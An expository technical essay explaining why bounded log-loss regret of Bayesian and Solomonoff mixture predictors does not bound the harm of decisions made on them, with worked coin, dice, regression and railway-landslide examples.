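# Why bounded log-loss regret does not bound the harm of acting on a mixture predictor

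## Mixture predictors and the log-loss guarantee

A mixture predictor is a forecasting rule that averages the probabilities that many hypotheses give. Each hypothesis has a weight that grows when it forecasts well and shrinks when it forecasts badly. For example, Laplace's rule for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow averages over coins of every possible bias. Later mixture predictors appear in data compression, statistics and theoretical models of intelligent agents.

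Mixture predictors are valued in large part for one guarantee. When forecasting error is measured by log loss, a mixture's total error exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by at most a constant known before any data arrive. This guarantee applies to forecasts, and whether it also limits the harm done by an agent acting on them is a separate question.

### Sequences, components and weights

Symbols arrive one at a time from a finite set, such as heads and tails or the words of a language. Before each symbol, a predictor uses the symbols seen so far to assign a probability to every possible next symbol. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the symbols of a sequence x gives the probability of x, so a predictor defines a probability distribution over sequences. The process that generates the data is also such a distribution, as Ryabko (2020) stresses in *Universal time-series forecasting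 with mixture predictors*, so both can appear in one formula.

Take a finite or countable list of distributions, the components, and write ν for any one of them. Give each a positive prior weight w(ν), so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture, ξ, is the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all components.

Bayes' rule then turns prior weights into posterior weights, the credence in each component once x has been seen:

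w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

The mixture's probability for the next symbol is the average of the components' probabilities for it, under the posterior weights.

Log loss scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A predictor that gave the outcome probability 1 loses nothing, one that gave it 1/2 loses 0.69, one that gave it 1/100 loses 4.6, and one that gave it 0 loses an infinite amount. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Since logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x as a whole.

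### The regret bound

Every term in the sum that defines ξ(x) is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

This inequality is dominance. Log-loss regret is the mixture's total log loss minus that of a chosen component, and dominance bounds it at once:

−ln ξ(x) + ln ν(x) = ln( ν(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(ν) ).

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the log-loss bound for every component of the mixture and every finite sequence. The proof assumes nothing about where the data came from, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses each symbol after seeing the forecast. Ryabko remarks that this takes some getting used to, because the constant depends only on the prior weight and not on the process behind the data.

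A reading of the bound that needs no true hypothesis comes from MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They treat the components as experts and the weights as trust. Whenever an expert forecasts better than the mixture, its share of the trust rises, and by the time the mixture has lost ln(1/w) more than that expert it is copying the expert exactly. The formula for posterior weights makes this precise, since rearranging it gives

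regret against ν = ln( w(ν | x) / w(ν) ).

A posterior weight cannot exceed 1, so the regret cannot exceed ln(1/w(ν)).

For example, consider a mixture of three components that assign a coin probabilities of heads of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, with prior weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. The coin lands heads, heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Toss | Mixture's probability of heads beforehand | Outcome | Posterior weights of the 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 coins | Mixture's total log loss (nats) | Regret against the 3/4 coin (nats) |
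|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | heads | 0.125, 0.500, 0.375 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.563 | heads | 0.056, 0.444, 0.500 | 1.269 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.611 | heads | 0.023, 0.364, 0.614 | 1.761 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 0.648 | tails | 0.048, 0.516, 0.435 | 2.804 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.597 | heads | 0.020, 0.432, 0.547 | 3.321 | 0.784 |

The forecast for the second toss, for instance, is 0.125 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.375 × 3/4 = 0.563. On the fourth toss, the log loss is 1.39 nats for the 3/4 coin and only 1.04 for the mixture, so the regret falls. The regret against the 3/4 coin cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, though it would approach that limit in an endless run of heads.

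Low regret means only that the mixture predicts almost as well as its best component, and that component may predict badly. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails. No component describes this pattern. The fair coin does best among them, and the mixture's total loss never exceeds the fair coin's by more than ln 2. But the fair coin loses 0.69 nats on every toss, while a rule that predicted the alternation would lose nothing. No choice of components fully removes this problem. Ryabko gives the standard argument that any predictor does no better than uniform guessing on the sequence formed by choosing, at each step, the symbol to which it gave the lowest probability.

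The comparison also applies only to components with positive weight, and a mixture can have at most countably many of these. Ryabko shows that for some uncountable sets of predictors, every Bayesian mixture over the set has regret that grows in proportion to time, even though another predictor keeps its regret per step near zero.

### When the truth is one of the components

A stronger result holds if μ, the distribution that generates the data, is one of the mixture's components. This assumption is called realizability.

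The stronger statement uses KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when the symbols come from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the possible symbols a.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If p gives heads probability 1 and q gives it 0.99, then KL(p‖q) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(q‖p) is infinite because tails has probability 0.01 under q and 0 under p.

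Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives a compact proof. At each step, take the KL divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities to the mixture's. Average it over the histories that μ produces, and add up the steps. The logarithms combine into a single one for the whole sequence, and dominance caps that logarithm:

total KL(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(x) · ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) ), summed over all sequences x of the given length.

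The right-hand side does not grow with the length of the sequence, so the divergence at each step must shrink towards zero on average. Hutter deduces that the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones. In the coin example, if the 3/4 coin is the true one, the expected number of tosses on which the mixture's probability of heads is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most 69, however many tosses there are.

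Without realizability, this convergence can fail even though the regret bound still holds. Suppose the list contains only the 1/4 and 3/4 coins, with equal weight, and the coin being tossed is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin and each tail divides them by three, so the odds keep rising and falling forever. Whenever heads lead by five, the mixture puts the chance of another head at 0.748, when the true chance is 0.5. It will later be badly wrong in the other direction too, yet its regret against either component never exceeds ln 2. Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the problems of learning without realizability, along with poorly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages. They add that the known optimality results for the actions of an agent that uses a mixture predictor, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

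The bound loosens only slightly when the mixture omits the true distribution but has a component close enough to it. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that if a component with weight w stays within a total KL divergence of c from the truth, the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c. This condition is strict because c has to cover the whole sequence. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads is close to fair, but the divergence between the two is 0.02 nats per toss, which adds up to 20 nats after a thousand tosses and keeps growing.

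### Solomonoff's mixture

One way to make realizability plausible is to put nearly everything on the list. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a mixture over all hypotheses that a computer program can express. In the form Hutter uses, each component gets the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. Short programs get high weight, a formal version of Occam's razor. Substituting this weight into the bound gives a total KL divergence of at most K(μ) · ln 2 nats, which is K(μ) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the convergence result for any computable truth to Solomonoff's paper of 1978. The constant is finite but need not be small: a truth whose shortest program runs to 10,000 bits allows up to 10,000 bits of excess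 loss.

Hutter considers the assumption that the truth is computable very weak because, he argues, all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. Sterkenburg calls it a commitment that is hard to evaluate. He also objects that changing the universal computer changes K, by an arbitrarily large amount for a given sequence, and that no program can carry out the ideal prediction. The second objection follows from Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which every symbol is one the predictor gave probability 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on that sequence, while the component that computes the sequence loses nothing. Any predictor that a machine can run therefore lacks the universal guarantee.

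Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend a modified form of the approach. They measure program length relative to all the information already available, and prove that a rival can then beat the mixture only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This partly answers the worry about the choice of computer, but the ideal remains incomputable, as they acknowledge. The dispute matters less for the regret bound, because dominance holds whether the mixture is over three coins or all programs, and only the constant changes.

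### Three ways of acting on a mixture

So far the mixture has only made forecasts. An agent can act on them in at least three ways, and the guarantee applies differently to each.

The most familiar way to act on a mixture predictor is to take the action with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. An agent that does this is called a plug-in agent, because it uses the mixture ξ in place of the unknown true distribution μ. Hutter gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The agent should carry the umbrella whenever the mixture's probability of rain is above 1/8. Its decision regret is its loss minus that of an agent that knows μ. The log-loss guarantee does imply a bound on decision regret for choices like this one, where losses are bounded and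 the action doesn't affect the weather. The rule of minimising expected loss also extends to agents whose actions affect what comes next. These agents plan ahead under the mixture. One example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent built on Solomonoff's prior.

An agent can also treat the mixture as a model of a demonstrator's behaviour and sample its own actions from it, without using a loss function to choose them. The components are then candidate policies, or rules the demonstrator might be following, and the symbol to predict is the demonstrator's next action. If the mixture gives a 2% probability to swerving across the road, the imitator swerves 2% of the time, even if the demonstrator never would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake can lead to completely different events, so the imitator may soon face situations that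 the demonstrator would never have got into. A language model trained purely to predict human text acts this way when it writes by sampling each next word from its predictions.

The remaining approach pursues a goal but penalises departures from the mixture. Developers fine-tune language models by a method of this type, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the objective. With the mixture ξ in the place of the original model, the agent looks for a policy π that maximises

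expected reward under π − β · KL(π‖ξ),

where the number β sets the price of straying. The hope is that a policy close to a model of trustworthy behaviour will itself be trustworthy. But the penalty measures KL(π‖ξ), with the agent's policy in first place. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that Bayesian imitation can only be relied on to make KL(trusted policy‖ξ) small, and a small value of each does not make the agent's policy close to the trusted one.

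In each of these cases the regret bound still holds for the symbols on which the mixture is scored. But it measures log loss in nats, whereas harm consists of lost money, injuries or permanently closed options. The agent's actions also affect which symbols are ever scored. Suwandi (2026) observes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that minimising log loss leaves predictions about untried actions unconstrained, and that a planner can favour the branches where its model is too optimistic. The question is whether a constant such as ln(1/w), or K(μ) bits, limits the harm done by an agent that minimises expected loss under a mixture, samples its actions from one, or optimises a goal while staying close to one.

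## What the guarantee gives a decision-maker when losses are bounded

The log-loss guarantee limits harm in repeated choices with bounded losses, such as choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. If the truth μ is one of the mixture's components, a plug-in agent's expected loss is close to that of an agent that knows μ. The derivation assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, since any fixed range can be rescaled to this one.

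### From KL divergence to decision regret

On a single step, let m be the action with the lowest expected loss under the truth μ, and s the action with the lowest expected loss under the mixture ξ. Write ℓ(a, s) for the loss from action s when the next symbol is a. The plug-in agent takes s, so its decision regret is the expected value of ℓ(a, s) − ℓ(a, m) under μ. Under ξ the expected value of the same difference is zero or negative, because s is the best action by ξ's probabilities. Subtracting it therefore cannot lower the total:

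regret = Σ μ(a) · [ℓ(a, s) − ℓ(a, m)] ≤ Σ (μ(a) − ξ(a)) · [ℓ(a, s) − ℓ(a, m)] ≤ Σ |μ(a) − ξ(a)|.

The last step uses the fixed range, since two losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. What remains is the total gap between the true probabilities and the forecast ones. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that gap to √(2d), where d is the KL divergence KL(μ‖ξ) for the next symbol. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, puts these steps together to get

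regret on one step ≤ √(2d).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.1 and the mixture's estimate is 0.2. The threshold for carrying the umbrella was 1/8, so the plug-in agent wrongly takes it, for an expected loss of 0.12 instead of 0.10, a regret of 0.02. The gap between the distributions is 0.2 and √(2d) is 0.27, so the regret is well within the bound. Because of the square root, the bound shrinks more slowly than the divergence, so even a divergence of 0.0001 nats allows a regret of 0.014.

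Now let D be the total KL divergence over n steps, which dominance keeps below ln(1/w(μ)), and let L be the informed agent's total expected loss. Adding up the single-step bounds gives a total regret of at most √(2nD), a result that Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had published earlier. Hutter's main theorem replaces the number of steps with the informed agent's loss:

total decision regret ≤ 2D + 2√(LD).

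The proof rests on an inequality for single steps. For every positive number A,

plug-in agent's loss ≤ (1 + A) · informed agent's loss + (2 + 1/A) · d.

The hard part is proving this, which Hutter does by reducing the case of any number of possible symbols to the case of two. Summing over the steps and setting A to √(D/L) then gives the theorem.

The table shows both bounds when an informed agent loses 0.1 per step on average and the truth has a prior weight of 1/1000, which makes D at most 6.9 nats.

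| Steps | Informed agent's loss, L | Regret bound √(2nD) | Regret bound 2D + 2√(LD) | Second bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 37 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 372 | 180 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 3,717 | 1,676 | 0.0017 |

Log-loss regret never exceeds its constant, but decision regret can keep growing, roughly as the square root of L. Decision regret therefore makes up a shrinking share of the total loss as L grows, and that share tends to zero. If the informed agent's loss stays finite forever, so does the plug-in agent's. Hutter also shows that no other way of choosing actions has an expected loss much below the plug-in agent's.

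### Counting errors

The guarantee is at its strongest when the truth is deterministic, meaning that μ gives probability 1 to a single sequence. Let the agent guess the symbol that the mixture considers most probable, and count one error for each wrong guess. When the guess is wrong, some other symbol had at least as much probability as the one that occurred, so the mixture gave the actual symbol at most 1/2. Its log loss on that step is at least one bit. But the true component has no log loss at all, so by the regret bound the mixture's total log loss is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. Therefore

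number of errors ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)).

With 1,024 equally weighted sequences, the agent makes at most ten errors, however long it continues. No deterministic method can improve on this bound in general. Hutter considers the class of all 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n. For any deterministic method, one of these sequences differs from the method's guess at every step, so the method makes n errors on it, which is log₂ of the number of sequences.

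When the truth is random, the error bound is also tight. In Hutter's example, each coin toss can be biased toward either side, independently of the other tosses. Suppose the more likely side always has a 51% chance. The class contains every possible pattern of biases, with equal weights, so past tosses give no information about the next one and the mixture always forecasts 50%. Over 10,000 tosses, an agent that knows the pattern makes 4,900 errors on average. An agent that relies on the mixture has to break ties, and in the worst pattern it always picks the less likely side and makes 5,100 errors on average. Its regret is therefore 200 errors, although the total KL divergence between the truth and the mixture is only 2 nats. Any other deterministic predictor has at least half this regret under some pattern.

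The example depends on probabilities close to the point where the best action changes. If the true probability is always at least ε away from 1/2, the total error regret on a binary sequence is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε², however long the sequence is.

### A dice game

Hutter applies the loss bound to gambling. A dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. A fixed rule decides which die the dealer throws each round, such as throwing the first whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. The gambler stakes $3 on a colour each round and gets back $5 if that colour comes up.

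A gambler who knows the rule backs the likelier colour, wins two rounds in three, and makes an average profit of 2/3 × $5 − $3, or 33 cents a round. A gambler who does not know it can use Solomonoff's mixture, for which D is at most K(μ) · ln 2. Profits run from −$3 to +$2, and rescaling them to losses between 0 and 1 lets the theorem apply. It follows that this gambler's expected total profit is positive after at most

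330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds.

For a rule whose shortest program is 100 bits, that is about 22,900 rounds, or 229 per bit. By then, a gambler who knew the rule would expect to be about $7,600 ahead. Hutter attributes the long wait to noise. The average profit per round is one-fifteenth of the $5 difference between winning and losing, and detecting a signal that weak takes on the order of 15² = 225 rounds per bit.

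With these numbers, the same inequality allows the gambler's expected total to fall to about −$2,100 near round 5,100 before it recovers. This is the worst case under the bound, and Hutter notes that the real turning point may come sooner. But the theorem does not take into account how much money the gambler has. Someone who started with $500 could be unable to pay the next stake long before the promised profit arrived, so the risk of ruin needs a separate analysis.

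### The premises

Hutter's argument uses four assumptions. He states three of them: losses lie in a fixed range, decisions do not influence the environment, and the mixture includes the true distribution. The fourth, that losses add up over time, is implicit in his definition of total loss as a sum.

- Losses lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between 0 and R instead, the total bound becomes 2RD + 2√(RLD). An agent for which one outcome is a million times worse than a normal bad day still has a guarantee, but its first term is a million times larger.
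- Actions do not affect later data. Both agents therefore face the same symbols, and choosing the best action for the present step is also best in the long run. An action that closes off later options breaks this premise.
- Harm adds up. A thousand losses of 0.1 count the same whether they are spread over years or arrive in a row and bankrupt the agent. The bound is also on expected loss, so an unlucky run can be worse.
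- The truth is one of the components. This premise enters only at the end, where dominance keeps D below ln(1/w(μ)). The loss bound in terms of D holds for any predictor at all, but without dominance D may grow with every step.

Hutter points out that the last premise can be relaxed a little. The truth may be a weighted average of finitely many components, because the mixture still dominates such an average. For example, someone might pick one of several coins at random and then toss it forever.

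### Good log loss and bad decisions

Without realizability, the log-loss bound may no longer limit decision regret, even against a component. For example, when an equal mixture of a 1/4 coin and a 3/4 coin predicts tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts keep swinging between the two. Before each toss, the agent may accept a bet that pays $1 on heads and costs $2 on tails. It should accept if the probability of heads is above 2/3. The mixture's probability exceeds 2/3 whenever heads lead tails by two or more, which happens about half the time in the long run. Each accepted bet loses 50 cents on average, so the expected loss is about $230 after 1,000 tosses and keeps growing by roughly 25 cents a toss. An agent that trusted the 1/4 coin would have refused every bet and lost nothing, even though the mixture's log-loss regret against that coin never exceeds ln 2.

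Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a less obvious failure, in which the mixture has lower log loss than every component but still leads to poor decisions. The task is to predict a number Y from an input X, with squared error as the loss. In their simplest simulation, each data point is generated by first flipping a fair coin. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is normally distributed around 0. On tails, both are exactly 0. The best prediction is therefore always Y = 0.

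The mixture averages over polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and each component assumes that the noise has the same variance at every X. That assumption is false, so no component matches the true distribution. The mixture does include the flat line at 0, which has the lowest squared error and the lowest KL divergence from the truth of any component. After 100 data points, the mixture's average prediction was a curve that strayed well away from 0, although one would expect the posterior weights to concentrate on the flat line.

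Grünwald and van Ommen measured the discrepancy in a version that replaced the polynomial terms with several independent inputs. Up to about 100 data points, the mixture's squared-error risk was around three times that of the best component, but its total log loss was lower, by more than 30 nats at around 90 points. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of such a large advantage would have been below e^(−30). They call this effect hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

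A mixture can do well on log loss and badly on squared error because an average of components can be unlike any of them. In the polynomial simulation, the mixture's predictive distribution has a much smaller variance at X = 0 than the best component's, so it gives a very high density to the points at exactly (0, 0), which make up half the data. Elsewhere its average prediction is wrong, which raises its log loss, but by less than the points at (0, 0) lower it. Squared error depends only on the average prediction, so the mistakes increase it and the high density at (0, 0) does not reduce it. Any single component whose log loss is near the best possible also has a squared error near the best possible.

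These simulations use an artificial kind of data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to see whether the same thing happens with real data. The advantage in log loss also disappeared after about 100 data points. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a related inconsistency for classification, so the problem is not limited to squared error. As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen raise each component's likelihood to a power below 1 before updating its weight, so that the weights change more slowly. In the polynomial example, their method used the data to set the power to about 0.4, which brought predictions close to the best. They recommend ordinary Bayesian updating for someone who cares only about log loss.

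### Log loss as an average over decisions

A decomposition that Mark Schervish published in 1989 helps explain how a good score can accompany bad decisions. Consider a yes/no decision with a threshold v, where the agent acts if its probability for an event is above v. Acting when the event does not happen costs v, and failing to act when it does happen costs 1 − v. With these costs, v is exactly the right place for the threshold. Now give the same forecast p to one agent at every threshold between 0 and 1, and add up their costs with the weight 1/(v(1 − v)):

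log loss of p = ∫ (cost at threshold v) / (v(1 − v)) dv, over v from 0 to 1.

If the event happens, the agents that failed to act are those with thresholds above p. Their losses add up to ∫ dv/v from p to 1, which is −ln p, the log loss. If the event does not happen, the corresponding calculation gives −ln(1 − p).

Log loss is a weighted total of the losses from all possible yes/no decisions. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 1/2 and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01, so decisions with low thresholds count heavily. The Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, is the same kind of total with a constant weight of 2.

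Expected regret relative to an agent that knows the truth cannot be negative at any threshold. Low KL divergence therefore requires low regret at almost every threshold, which makes the bound √(2d) possible. Regret relative to a component can be negative at some thresholds and offset positive regret at others. For example, the mixture does worse than the 1/4 coin on the fair-coin bet, which has a threshold of 2/3. It makes up the difference at thresholds between 1/4 and 1/2, where an agent that trusted the 1/4 coin would turn down favourable bets, but this doesn't help an agent that faces only the bet at 2/3.

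### Forecasts for every bounded agent

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, study what a forecaster must do to serve all agents at once, whatever their payoffs, as long as the payoffs lie between −1 and 1. They compare each agent with one that is told only the overall frequency of the event. A forecaster can score well and still leave some agents worse off than this benchmark. In one of their examples, an event happens on half of the days, and a forecaster declares it certain or impossible each day and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score averages 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 1/2. Suppose an agent gains 0.9 if it bets on the event and is right, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong, while a bet against the event gains 0.1 or loses 0.9. This agent should bet on the event whenever its probability is above 0.1. It earns an average of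 0.3 a day by following the forecaster, but 0.4 by following the constant forecast.

The example carries over to log loss if the forecaster announces 92% and 8% instead of certainty. The forecasts then lose 0.57 nats a day, compared with 0.69 for the constant forecast, and the agent takes the same actions as before. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, under every bounded scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, a forecaster can perform well while some other agent's regret grows in proportion to time.

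Calibration is one sufficient condition. It requires the event to happen on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. But calibration is hard to achieve quickly, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is not necessary. They define the U-calibration error as the largest regret of any agent with payoffs in the range. Up to a factor of two, this error equals the regret at the worst single threshold, so gains at other thresholds cannot offset it as they can under log loss. Their algorithm keeps the error to the order of √T after T rounds for any sequence of events. It draws each forecast at random around the event's frequency so far, so that an agent at any threshold acts as if it were running a good learning algorithm of its own.

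The randomness is essential because an opponent can force a high U-calibration error on any deterministic forecaster by always choosing the outcome the forecaster rates less probable, as in Putnam's diagonal argument. A mixture predictor is deterministic, so its log-loss guarantee, which holds for every sequence, cannot imply a low U-calibration error for every sequence.

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, show that with K possible outcomes, the best regret a forecaster can guarantee for every bounded agent is of order √(KT). They also prove that forecasting the frequencies so far, which works very well for squared error, gives some bounded agent regret proportional to T. Earlier U-calibrated forecasters had regret of order √T even on squared error, where order log T is possible. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*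 (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a single forecaster whose regret is close to √T for every bounded agent and log T for those whose losses vary smoothly with the forecast.

The standard of comparison is still modest, because an agent can match the best constant forecast while missing every pattern in the data. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee at almost the same rate. It limits how much any agent could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, for example by staying home every time it chose to go out. Neither guarantee requires the truth to be on a list of hypotheses. Both still require payoffs in a fixed range and add them up over time. Both also compare the agent's actions with alternatives on the same sequence of events, which assumes that different actions would not have changed those events.

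## How one rare, costly error fits inside the regret bound

Hutter's loss bound for a plug-in agent still holds when one outcome is far worse than the others, but it can be too loose to rule out disaster. A mixture of only two components shows that this can happen even when the log-loss regret never exceeds seven nats.

### A train and a landslide

A railway line runs beneath an unstable slope. Each day an agent decides whether to run the train. Running it earns 1, but if there is a landslide that day the railway loses 100,000. Keeping the train in the station earns nothing. The agent sees the slope every day, and its decisions don't affect when landslides happen.

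The truth gives a landslide a probability of 0.001 a day and has a prior weight of 0.001. A rival gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹ and has the remaining 0.999. On the first day, the mixture's probability of a landslide is

0.001 × 0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

Under the mixture, running the train has an expected cost of 0.1, which is below the gain of 1, so the plug-in agent runs it. The true expected cost is 100. The chance of at least one landslide in 1,000 days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The table shows a run in which the first landslide comes on day 1,001.

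| Point in the run | Posterior weight of the truth | Expected cost of running the train, by the mixture | Regret against the truth so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | 0.00100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| After 500 quiet days | 0.00061 | 0.061 | −0.500 |
| After 1,000 quiet days | 0.00037 | 0.037 | −1.000 |
| After the landslide | 0.997 | 99.7 | 6.905 |

Each day without an accident is evidence for the rival, so the agent's estimate of the danger falls until the accident happens. Throughout this period the mixture has lower log loss than the truth, so someone who judged forecasters by their record would prefer the mixture on the morning of the accident. That day, the mixture's log loss is 14.8 nats and the truth's is 6.9, which brings the regret to just under its limit of ln 1000, or 6.908 nats.

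After the landslide, the agent stops running the train. It would start again only after about 10,500 days in a row without another landslide, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 36,000. But the first landslide has already caused a loss of 100,000. The true expected loss is 99 for each day the train runs, and the first landslide takes 1,000 days to arrive on average, so the expected decision regret is about 99,000 compared with an informed agent that never runs the train and loses nothing.

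More prior weight on the truth would help. At 10%, the agent would keep the train in the station at first and start running it only after about 2,400 quiet days in a row. There is a 9% chance of that many quiet days before any landslide. An agent that let any hypothesis with a prior weight of at least 0.001 veto an action would never run the train.

### Why larger stakes loosen the guarantee

The first term of Hutter's bound on total decision regret, 2D, grows in proportion to the range of possible losses. For the railway, that range is about 100,000 and D is at most 6.9 nats, so the first term is about 1.4 million. Running the train every day regardless of the evidence would add an average of 99 a day to the regret, so even that policy would stay within the bound for the first 16,000 days.

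A tighter proof would not remove this problem. Suppose landslides are half as likely under both components and twice as costly. The prior weights are the same, so the limit on log-loss regret is still 6.9 nats. The expected costs are also the same, so the agent still runs the train. But the first landslide now takes 2,000 days on average, and the expected decision regret doubles to 198,000. Repeating the change makes the decision regret arbitrarily large.

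Hutter's theorem limits expected loss. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) instead proves a limit that the agent's regret exceeds only with a small, chosen probability, and shows that the way the limit depends on that probability cannot be improved much. This result too requires a bounded loss, and multiplying the stakes by 100,000 multiplies the limit by the same factor.

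Log loss might also seem to account for rare disasters already, because it is a weighted total over yes/no decisions in which a low threshold v gets the high weight 1/(v(1 − v)). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests that this emphasis may be desirable when one error does much more harm than the other. The railway should stop the train when the probability of a landslide is above 0.00001, and at that threshold the weight is about 100,000.

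However, the costs of the two errors in this total are always v and 1 − v, which add up to 1, so the weight depends on the ratio between the costs and not on their size. On that scale the agent's regret on the first day is 0.00099, and in the railway's money it is 100,000 times as much. The high weight also applies only to a very narrow range of thresholds. Adding up the regret at every threshold between the mixture's forecast of 10⁻⁶ and the true 10⁻³ gives a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats.

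Sharma (2026) proves a related limit in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*. If a decision has a fixed threshold, and the true probability is a distance h below it while the forecast is the same distance above, the agent chooses wrongly and its regret is h. Under log loss, or any other scoring rule whose weight is bounded near the threshold, the excess score is at most a constant times h². The ratio of regret to excess score therefore grows without limit as h shrinks, so no constant multiple of the excess score can bound the regret.

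### Stakes that grow over time

The difference between h and h² matters most when forecasts improve while the stakes rise. For example, two components could predict a series of coin tosses, numbered from t = 2. The truth gives heads a probability of 1/2 + 1/(2t), and the rival gives it 1/2 − 1/(2t). Their forecasts differ by 1/t, so they are 0.75 and 0.25 at t = 2 but 0.505 and 0.495 at t = 100.

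The KL divergence between the two forecasts is about 2/t² on toss t, which sums to only 1.35 nats over infinitely many tosses. So the evidence that could separate the two components is finite, and neither posterior weight tends to 0 or 1. With equal prior weights, the rival ends up with more weight than the truth in about one run in five, but the mixture's log-loss regret never exceeds ln 2.

Suppose that on toss t the agent must bet t dollars, at even odds, on heads or tails. Betting on heads wins a dollar on average, and betting on tails loses a dollar. In the runs where the rival stays ahead, the plug-in agent bets on tails and falls two dollars further behind the informed agent on every toss. Averaged over all runs, the shortfall settles at about 40 cents a toss. If the stake had stayed at one dollar, an agent that bet on tails a million times would have fallen only about $27 behind.

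*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent whose possible losses are unbounded. The agent sees an input and either commits to acting on it or abstains. The inputs come from a distribution whose average size is infinite, and the reward for committing can fall in proportion to the input's size. Any agent that always commits on its first step can therefore have infinite expected regret from that one action. Even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out where committing would be beneficial if every input is far from anything familiar, and its best policy is then to abstain every time.

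### Hypotheses that agree until a decisive moment

In the railway example, the rival differed from the truth every day, though only slightly. A component can also make exactly the same forecasts as the truth for years and then depart from them. Until that moment, the data multiply the weights of both by the same factor, so

posterior weight of rival / posterior weight of truth = prior weight of rival / prior weight of truth.

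Past data cannot change this ratio. If the rival starts with 1,000 times the truth's weight, it still has 1,000 times the weight when they first disagree, so the mixture's prediction is close to the rival's. The mixture then incurs about ln 1000 nats more log loss than the truth, and the rival loses its influence, as on the day of the landslide.

If the truth is deterministic and has prior weight w, the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) errors, but the bound does not restrict when they occur. If the truth's shortest program is 10,000 bits long, the bound allows 10,000 errors, including one on the day when an error would do the most harm.

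Some rivals of this kind need extra bits. A program that copies the truth until day N and then switches has to contain N and an instruction to switch. If these add 20 bits, the program has about a millionth of the truth's weight. How much harm a small weight can do depends on the decision. A rival that predicts no risk needs 99% of the weight to get the train running when the true risk is 0.001, but a rival that predicts a landslide with certainty needs only 0.001% to keep the train in the station on a safe day.

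The second effect can be useful. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) relies on it to make an agent cautious. An agent with an open-minded prior cannot rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. This gives it a reason to avoid novelty, though the same open-mindedness can let a mixture mispredict a late change.

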